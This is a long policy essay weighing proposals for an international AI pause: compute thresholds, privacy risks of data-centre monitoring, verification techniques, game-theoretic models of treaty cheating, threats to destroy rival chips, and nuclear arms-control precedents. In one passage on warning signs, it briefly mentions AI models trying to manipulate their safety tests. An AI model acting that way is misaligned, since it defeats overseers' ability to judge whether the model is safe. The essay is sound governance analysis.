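Some critics think it is a mistake to regulate AI by the amount of computation used in training, even while that amount remains large. In a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

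A developer can stay below a threshold by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's draft would require approval for a run of that size but not prohibit it, because it is below the limit on post-training.

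A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as developers spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Regulators could then be reviewing dozens of unremarkable models but not a smaller, more dangerous one.

Defenders of thresholds accept many of these criticisms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds simple but imprecise, and treats them as a way to decide which models deserve closer attention. Heim and Koessler similarly describe them as one tool among many in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would supplement thresholds with tests of what models can do, and they see promise in effective compute, a measure that adjusts for better algorithms.

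This is a good defence of a law that requires companies to report or test large models, since a mistake usually means unnecessary paperwork or a missed test. It is a weaker defence of a treaty that relies on a threshold to prevent extinction. To address this, MIRI would restrict research as well. If methods stopped improving, computation would be a much better guide to what a model could do, so the case for MIRI's threshold depends heavily on its research ban.

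Even then, the growing use of inference would make a threshold on training computation less reliable. Many models give better answers when they spend more computation on a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could therefore become as powerful as one trained above it. The gains have limits, since a model as weak as GPT-4 might waste most of the computation if given 100,000 times as much. But a threshold that counted inference would have to consider how people used a model as well as how its developer trained it.

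The shift to inference also makes large data centres more important in one way. Someone with a copied model and a home computer can run it slowly for a few tasks, but running a million copies to do research still takes an enormous number of chips. Controls on hardware could therefore limit large-scale uses of AI even after training became cheap. To enforce those limits, inspectors would need to know what work the models were doing and for whom.

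## Whether monitoring AI would mean monitoring its users

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, so equipment that monitors what a model is doing can also reveal a lot about the person using it. In July 2026 this risk to privacy became one of the most common objections to Plan A. Some critics called its chip controls a "global panopticon", and supporters answered that they were ordinary industrial regulation. The critics were mostly objecting to monitoring equipment inside data centres, while the supporters were mostly defending rules for the companies that make, buy and house chips.

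### What the taps could see

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, contains the most detailed privacy objection. It points out that inspectors would tap the optical cables in data centres, where they could read prompts and answers as plain text. Nearly all AI work would take place in those data centres, and Plan A predicts that most of the economy will depend on AI. The prompts could therefore include a company's product designs or a candidate's campaign plans. The essay compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

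Plan A includes a privacy rule called zero data retention, under which the operator of an AI service does not store users' prompts or the answers they receive. According to the critic, the plan would limit how much of the world's computing power could run under this rule.

| Privacy rule | Cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined | Compared with the world's stock in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
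| Zero data retention for consumers | 100 thousand | 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | 5 times |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | 5,000 times |

Only fairly weak models could run in the first tier. The critic does not define the second tier, but one reader guessed that operators would delete a conversation unless an automatic filter linked it to something dangerous.

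The top cap fits Plan A's forecasts only for the mid-2030s. The first two tiers could cover half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. After the hundredfold growth the plan expects between 2030 and 2033, they would cover less than 1%. In his reply, Kokotajlo did not dispute the critic's figures but said the plan would still work with "a much larger fraction" of inference under zero data retention.

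A small share of computing power could still cover a large share of private conversations. The second tier alone is five times the size of the world's stock of computing power in May 2026, and companies' AI agents would presumably do much of the work outside it. But companies also have secrets, as do the newspapers, law firms and political parties that would use those agents.

The critic's complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. If either country broke the limits on AI development, the other could destroy its data centres, but no similar threat protects privacy. China would be unlikely to risk its own economy to stop American officials from reading Americans' conversations. The critic calls the privacy rule "completely detachable" and expects governments to drop it. Another reader asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could propose the same deal without the privacy rule.

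Kokotajlo replied that governments could abuse any of the alternatives. He thinks surveillance would be worse in a race, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. In his view, only a full shutdown could plausibly be called safer in this respect. He is probably right that a government with the only powerful AI could spy on people very effectively. But Plan A, unlike a race, would require taps in every large data centre.

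The writer Ramez Naam, quoted by thezvi, says Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that its authors want to prevent authoritarian rule but thinks their proposals would lead to it. thezvi objects that Naam is comparing Plan A with a world where AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. The objection is fair if superintelligence is near, but it does not make the privacy rule any easier to enforce.

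### Medicines, banks and chatbots

Scott Alexander answered the critics in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares chip regulation to the control of medicines such as Xanax to argue that the burden would fall on a few large firms, while most people would notice nothing. He guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 40th to the 75th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. A chip expert he consulted guessed from the 20th to the 95th. Alexander also expects chips to cost perhaps a few percent more, which matters little when the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year.

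The comparison with controlled medicines is a convincing answer to the claim that regulating chip factories leads to tyranny, but it is a weaker defence of privacy. Pharmacies must record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can search, so the system tracks individual patients. Those records also reveal far less about a person than years of conversations with an AI would.

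Alexander adds that people already live with a lot of monitoring. His bank knows when he buys a $9.99 sandwich, and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over troubling posts about gun violence, months before the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees debated whether to warn the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. Alexander finds it ironic that Plan A, with its zero data retention for consumers, might be the only way to end this kind of monitoring.

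That would be true of the first tier, which amounts to one H100-equivalent for every 80,000 people, and partly true of the second. Most AI work would have no such protection.

The bank and the chatbot company also differ from a tap because they are private businesses that hold their own records, which officials normally need a legal reason to obtain. A commenter on the critic's essay wrote that the American government can already demand recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but would have to lie to the company about its reasons to get the rest. With equipment attached to the hardware, the government could get access without asking the company.

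Alexander says data centres training AI would have to prove they were running the code they claimed to run. He does not discuss what that proof might expose, which is the critic's main concern.

### The January export rules

Alexander lists five strict chip controls to show that such controls can pass almost unnoticed, and says the Trump administration enacted them all in January 2026. They require chipmakers to check their customers' identities, make sure those customers check the identities of their own customers, and certify that nobody will pass on models trained on the chips without telling the government. They also require physical protection for the chips and testing by an outside laboratory.

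The official text supports most of this list, but its scope is much narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, covers exports of certain chips to China and Macau. It relaxed the earlier policy of presuming refusal, and officials now consider each application separately. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the change applies only to chips below a set level of performance.

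The controls on Alexander's list are conditions for getting one of these licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the Chinese buyer to have procedures for screening customers, and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product's performance and security. According to the law firm Fenwick, exporters must also verify that buyers and their cloud customers will not transfer models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed to the bureau. Any cloud provider must have physical security where it keeps the chips.

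Alexander acknowledges later in his essay that the rules were part of a plan to sell chips to China. The rules are a good precedent for making chip companies investigate their customers. But an American company buying chips for a data centre in Texas does not need one of these licences, and none of the conditions lets an official see what users ask a model. The rules therefore lend little support to the idea that Plan A would merely extend existing monitoring.

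### The ban on new open-weight models

The most definite loss of privacy under Plan A is its ban on new open-weight models, which Alexander calls "a genuine cost to freedom." After 2030 the United States and China would stop large companies from producing them, but nobody would search people's computers for old ones.

Someone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without any outsider seeing the conversation. A medium-sized company can run one on servers it controls, and people without the hardware can buy access from a small provider that competes on privacy, such as Tinfoil. All of them could keep using existing models under the ban, but those models would fall further behind the monitored ones every year.

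Few people run their own models, and one commenter doubted that everyone else would lose much. The critic answered with the standard argument for strong encryption. If a reasonable share of the public uses a private option, the government cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt. People who have never needed it can also switch if they come under surveillance. This is a good argument for keeping private models available, but it is stronger for encryption, because messaging apps can turn encryption on for everyone at almost no cost.

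Alexander suspects that open-weight models may disappear anyway. The most recent ones cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts companies would give away models that cost $10 billion. The critic also thinks open-weight models probably won't stay legal throughout an intelligence explosion, but sees no reason to stop defending them.

The main argument for the ban is the risk of misuse. When a company runs its own model, it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off attackers. In 2026 the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable, fearing that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after the company promised more safeguards. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards, and a secret AI project could run it.

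Kokotajlo nevertheless told the critic that "Plan A would still work OK without the open-weights ban," meaning that it would still be better than the other proposals so far. When another reader warned that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped that the defences the plan would build in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. This would rely heavily on defences that do not exist yet, and it will not reassure anyone who considers engineered diseases the most urgent danger from AI. But if the chip agreement can work without the ban, governments can decide on each separately. They could test each new model and forbid publication only of those that would substantially help a terrorist.

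Plan A would ban open models but require research to be published, so that anyone with enough computing power could build something comparable. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. This would make it hard for any one government to censor what AI tells people. Privacy would benefit less, because all ten companies would run their models in monitored data centres. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish.

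*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that users who want to know whether an AI is secretly working against them would learn more from published research than from open weights, because training code and data are easier to audit. A reader replied that researchers currently have more techniques for examining a finished model. One author then conceded that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which only AI systems could examine in full.

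### What inspectors need to see

To enforce limits on training, inspectors do not need to know what anybody asked a chatbot. The United Nations brief on verification says it is or soon will be possible to check how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training and inference. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by an engineering company, gives examples of claims that a developer might have to prove:

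- Certain chips are doing only inference.
- The model running on them is one that has passed its safety tests.
- A training run is using the agreed code and data.

None of these claims is about a particular user, but the obvious way to check the first two involves users' conversations. Inspectors would rerun a sample of recorded prompts, much as they would repeat parts of a training run, and see whether the same answers came out. Someone would have to store the prompts and answers for the machine that did this, which conflicts with zero data retention. The checks and zero data retention could coexist if inspectors chose their samples almost immediately and the operator deleted everything soon afterwards.

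*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes running the checks on computers cut off from all outside networks. The design could verify that chips were doing inference, and also that people were not using approved models for blacklisted purposes. The second check requires a person or program to judge what users are doing. A government could therefore install the equipment to count computation and later use it to police conversations, with little change to the hardware.

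Isolation also protects models much better than it protects users. By one estimate, engineers could limit leaks from a sealed machine to about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a spy would need about 250 years to extract a model with a trillion parameters. But the same leak could carry about ten million characters of text a day, enough for thousands of short conversations.

Other methods would not require anyone to read users' prompts. One is to limit how fast each rack of chips can communicate. Answering users takes only a few megabytes a second per rack, but at a limit of 10 megabytes a second, sending one full training update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. Decentralised training needs much less communication, however, and a rough calculation based on one such method suggests that the limit might slow training only tenfold.

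Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed a more precise test in 2026. The operator would rerun samples on its own machine and show inspectors only digital fingerprints of the data and proof that each answer came from a small input and a limited amount of computation. Reproducing an answer to a very long prompt takes about two megabytes of input, while a large training run would take around a million times as much. The operator could therefore show, without revealing any conversations, that it was not training a model. The method is new, and specialists are still working out whether a cheater could get around it.

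Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could do the same job. In one small experiment, proving that a model had produced a piece of text took over a million times as long as producing it. Inspectors could compensate by checking only one token (a word or part of a word) in every billion, which would use about 0.1% of a data centre's computing power. Some experts expect the proofs to need about 10,000 times more computing power than that, because each would have to cover all the text that came before. The same checks would then take ten times the data centre's total computing power.

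*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. For example, they could install simple monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without exposing the data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system that would protect privacy and fit into existing data centres, but it is still a working draft whose author invites readers to find mistakes.

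Even with well-designed monitoring equipment, users would need legal protection, because a government could replace the equipment or order the operator to keep copies. A treaty could forbid inspectors to take any content out of a data centre and set a deadline for deleting samples. National laws could deny police and intelligence agencies access to the monitoring devices and require a warrant for any conversation an operator still held. Independent courts could enforce such laws against their own government, but China's courts answer to the Communist Party. Users' privacy in China would therefore depend almost entirely on what the equipment could physically reveal.

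Governments might protect privacy better if their own secrets were at risk. One commenter imagined several European governments using the same company's AI for confidential work. Each would want proof that the others were not spying on it, so they would audit the data centres together, and ordinary customers might benefit from the same safeguards. The critic doubted that Europe would offer this service to foreigners and expected start-ups to do more for privacy. But start-ups such as Tinfoil need models they can run themselves, and Plan A would stop the supply of new models of this kind.

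## Whether rival states would keep the agreement

Inspections can reveal cheating, but they do not remove the temptation to cheat. The United States and China are each safer if both hold back than if they race, but if one holds back while the other secretly goes ahead, the cheater may gain a decisive advantage. The Harvard fellow Shlomit Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is therefore rational for either country only if it has good reason to think the other is holding back too.

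Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers on this temptation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by assigning a value to each of four possible outcomes for the country concerned.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose two rival countries each value survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They share control equally unless one advances its AI while the other pauses, in which case the one that advances gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. A country does better by advancing whatever its rival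 does. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both advance and each gets 1.0 instead of 2.5.

### Stopping alone

A country could escape the trap by pausing whatever its rival does, but Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to buy only about six months. Gan's model gives twelve, even though the follower starts six months behind. The difference comes from how followers make progress:

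dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. Both are measured on a scale from 0, an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the sum is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a, grows at rate γ as the country adds chips, and speeds up as its models get better at helping with research (φ). The second half is diffusion, which is what the follower picks up from the leader through publications, leaks, spying and imitation. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap (δ, 10.6% in the model). Diffusion falls to zero if the follower gets ahead.

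At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, there is less to copy each month, and the follower increasingly relies on its own slower research. This is why a six-month lead can take a year to close. However, Gan assumed the twelve-month figure, taking it from the AI Futures Project and choosing the rate of diffusion to match it.

If diffusion is this important, a partial American slowdown might reduce the US lead less than expected. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his proposed limit on companies' research compute might slow AI progress by 25 to 50% and let China catch up only a little. In Gan's model, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it devotes at least 0.86% of its compute to making models more capable.

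Keeping a narrow lead does not make the world much safer, though. Gan finds that some domestic safety rules would backfire if the rival kept racing. A monthly limit on risk would cut the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raise the danger from both countries' AI from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, and so lets a less careful rival catch up.

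### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Under an agreement, both countries would pay for monitoring that might expose a cheater. Gan measures its strength by m, the average number of times a month that it would detect an ongoing violation. The other country has a response window of w months before the cheater gains a decisive advantage, and the chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts its own programme, and both are back in the race, worth 1.0 to each. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

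2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383. With a twelve-month window, m has to be at least 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time.

Monitoring also has to be worth paying for. In the model it costs each country 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is therefore possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement:

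0.383 ÷ w ≤ 0.0556

The window has to be at least 6.89 months, because with a shorter one the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

### Why time runs out

During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating in the second year therefore has more hardware than it would have had on the first day, so it catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

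| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. They would willingly keep the agreement only until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. That date varies greatly with Gan's assumptions.

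| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
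| The leader's rival also has less time to respond as compute grows | 12.4 |

The shared safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. The figure of 31.8 months reflects the example's 36-month pause. After 31.8 months, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

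### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring and the game's risks of catastrophe are also illustrative choices. The model's description of AI progress relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating engineering to surpassing every human scientist. The general result is that a secret project needs less and less time as compute grows, if everything else stays the same. That result is much more believable than any of the dates.

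The choice of risk figures matters especially because the punishment for cheating is a race. Gan's simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% in a race that starts immediately, twice the figure in the game. At that level of risk, a government that caught its rival cheating would prefer to stay paused and hope for the best. Its threat to restart would be believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation would last from then until month 10.4.

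In the model, being overtaken also counts as a defeat. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader in the simulation, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the top of the scale first. Cheating therefore succeeds only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military crisis.

In this model, deterring cheating also takes much less monitoring than safety would require. A 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. MIRI thinks a single successful breakout could kill everyone, so it could not be satisfied with an agreement that only made cheating unattractive.

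### What this means for a five-year pause

Plan A's pause would run from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's main assumptions, both governments would want to abandon it before the end of the second year. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to roughly three years if the trend in the table continued.

Plan A differs from the example in two ways, one that would make an agreement easier to keep and one that would make it harder. First, compute would grow more slowly, by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040 according to a supplement that Forethought cites, compared with Gan's factor of four. Second, the two countries would be much more alike, because China would have more than half as much compute as the United States and companies would have to publish their research. When two countries have equally good models, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement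 can last only if a small lead is harmless.

Gan gives a formula for how long cooperation between equal rivals would last. If a breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as a country would normally make in the first year at full speed, cooperation lasts 12.4 months with Gan's rate of compute growth. With Plan A's slower growth, it lasts between 22 months and five years. A five-year pause would therefore last only at the slowest growth in that range, unless monitoring were cheaper than Gan assumes or the agreement included other safeguards.

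Capping chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, would be the most direct safeguard, because the window shortens as chips accumulate. Governments could also require faster detection each year, or agree to shorter pauses and renew them.

### The price of openness

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Plan A itself estimates that these would be small, in which case cooperation might last much longer than in the example. But governments have usually refused inspections for a reason other than the resources required.

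*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rival states seldom agree to limit arms because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors checking a base for banned weapons, for example, also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, because a government can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits.

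An agreement requires monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating likely to fail, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a dangerous military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would leave the other exposed. No deal is then possible, even if both sides would benefit from limits.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

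- After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had no banned weapons programme left to hide. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.
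- During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The two countries accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought the inspectors would learn little else.

These cases show that secrecy can block an agreement that both sides would otherwise want. How much secrecy would matter for AI depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements are harder to reach when military uses are difficult to tell from civilian ones, and when the technology is widely used in the armed forces and the economy. Agreements almost never emerged for technologies with both features, such as drones and cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe place in a "dead zone".

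Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a power programme can hide a weapons programme. But nuclear technology has few uses, so states could accept close inspections because the inspectors saw little else. A data centre that trains one company's models is somewhat similar. One that also runs banks, factories and military planning is much closer to the dead zone. The problem would therefore probably be worse under Plan A, whose data centres would run most of the economy, than under MIRI's draft.

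Monitoring devices that reveal little and the publication of AI research would both ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. But neither would help much with military work, which governments would be most afraid to expose.

### Destroying each other's chips

When monitoring finds that one country has violated the agreement, the other needs a way to respond. In Gan's model, the other country restarts the race. Under Plan A, that race could be extremely fast because of all the chips built since the agreement. Plan A therefore proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can disable the other's new chips but would expect to lose its own in return. A government can threaten sabotage without a treaty, but under this proposal both countries would deliberately make themselves vulnerable to it.

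Kokotajlo describes two ways for each country to cut off its rival's computing power if the agreement collapsed. Each country's chips could require regular codes from the rival and stop working without them. Each country could also build its new data centres near its rival, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, China could seize the American sites and the United States could seize the Chinese ones, though the staff would probably destroy the chips first to keep them from the enemy. Kokotajlo thinks seizing these sites would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington. He would use both methods, since some politicians distrust technical switches and others would never agree to build abroad.

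In its critique, Forethought argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works against the plan, because the threat of retaliation would protect a state that cheated. Fear of a counterstrike stops a nuclear power from attacking. By the same reasoning, if America broke the agreement, China would not destroy America's data centres for fear of losing its own.

The cheater might also have copied its models and methods to another site before the attack. China could then lose its data centres and still be behind. It might even fall from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth, because each country would be left with the older chips it had in storage. To prevent the cheater from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and by the late 2030s that would mean most of the physical economy on both sides.

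Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy two economies before anyone could check it.

False alarms are a serious problem under a treaty, as they are with sabotage outside one, because nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. During the Cold War, each side had radar that could detect an attack and knew that the other had it too. The critic who objected to Plan A's privacy rule compares the new arrangement to nuclear deterrence in which the only warning comes from a panel of quarrelling experts who decide that an attack has probably begun.

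Governments might also use the threat in other disputes, such as a war over Taiwan. The critic imagines China deciding that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and that it could therefore gain an advantage by destroying both countries' chips. An erratic president might do the same for no good reason. Leaders who foresaw this would hesitate to accept a definite new danger to reduce a less certain one from AI.

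Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the enormous economic cost of destroying chips is intentional, because governments would otherwise threaten to do it over tariffs. But if they could never do it, they could not stop a country from building superintelligence. He wants them to destroy chips only in response to something they fear more than losing much of their own economy, and to handle lesser disputes with ordinary pressure such as trade restrictions.

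This is a reasonable answer to the worry about tariffs if both countries would suffer about equally, but not if one depends much less on chips. The high cost also makes governments less likely to act against real cheating, especially when the danger is uncertain. Kokotajlo accepts this and describes a future president who believes researchers have made superintelligence safe and tells American companies to go ahead. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their economies over them, so they let it happen.

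He still considers that better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the evidence, and governments convinced of disaster could still intervene. He worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. He says anyone who finds that risk unacceptable should support a full shutdown instead.

### Settling disputes before the last resort

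Under Plan A, governments that disagree can complain or destroy each other's chips, but they have no agreed way to resolve the dispute. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to prevent the stronger country from simply imposing the result. Two governments about to give each other this much power over their economies would want to know what would happen before either used it. The critic also doubts that the gap is an oversight, since a procedure that satisfied Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

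One author replied that publishing research and making chips destructible would be a large improvement even if governments had to settle everything else case by case. That may be true once an agreement exists, but those terms give a cautious government little reason to join. MIRI's draft does set deadlines for explanations and inspections, though either founding country could block a decision against itself.

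Wagman proposes negotiating over warning signs instead of the general pace of AI. Governments would agree in advance which signs require specified work to slow or stop, before models reach a dangerous level. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, stronger attempts by models to manipulate their tests, a sudden jump in a company's use of chips, or methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

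Such a list would give governments something closer to a clear warning and leave them less to argue about. They could measure the use of chips fairly easily, but they would often have to interpret whether a model had tried to manipulate a test, and each government would have a reason to interpret its own companies' results generously.

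## Whether governments would sign

Lists of warning signs, inspections and penalties matter only if governments agree to them. Governments came closest to placing a whole technology under international control in 1946, when the United States proposed handing the dangerous parts of atomic energy to a world authority.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to find ways of controlling atomic energy and eliminating atomic weapons. The United States, the only country with the bomb, had fewer than a dozen. The American proposal began with a report from a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, developed many of the report's ideas.

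The group concluded that inspectors could not enforce a ban on bombs if each country kept its own nuclear industry. The same uranium and plants could serve a power station or a weapon, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. The group therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors, under licence. Any government that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would gain little over its rivals.

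MIRI's draft treaty uses the same reasoning when it treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Plan A's idea of putting American data centres near China and Chinese ones near America resembles the spreading of plants.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite.

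| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up international control | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up once the controls worked | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Owned and run by the authority | Owned by each country |
| Checks | Inspectors with access to every country | National laws at first; periodic inspections offered in 1947 |
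| Punishment | No veto | Veto kept |

Each proposal required the other country to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project and let foreigners survey its territory for uranium while the United States still had its weapons. Secrecy was one of the few advantages the Soviet Union had, and the surveyors would have learned where its industry was. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

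The veto mattered less than one would expect from the argument about it. Acheson thought Baruch's demand to remove it was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules. But the demand gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the United Nations. MIRI's draft avoids this dispute by letting the United States and China each block any decision.

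At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not bring it into force. Talks continued without result until after the Soviet bomb test of 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. He had little reason to accept permanent control of a technology he expected to master within a few years.

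In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the debate over international control of nuclear weapons from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI. They found that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical plans, but that the support may be weak or cynical. Some American officials backed international control partly because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. Secrecy made the debate worse, since few people outside the government knew enough to judge the proposals. Scientists had influence but needed political skill to use it. Public pressure often favoured cooperation, though the public was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the resulting policy as muddling through more than grand strategy.

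The order of steps would be less of an obstacle with AI, because the United States and China both train advanced models and could stop on the same day. Neither would have to destroy a unique weapon first. They could still disagree about order, however. China would be opening its data centres to inspectors while the United States still owned most of the world's AI chips, and China might suspect that the Americans were looking for targets.

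### Why unequal terms worked for most countries

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required much less than Baruch had proposed. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. All other members had to give up the right to build any and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they could expect help with civilian nuclear power, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

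Nearly every country eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. American security guarantees also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and some governments never wanted one.

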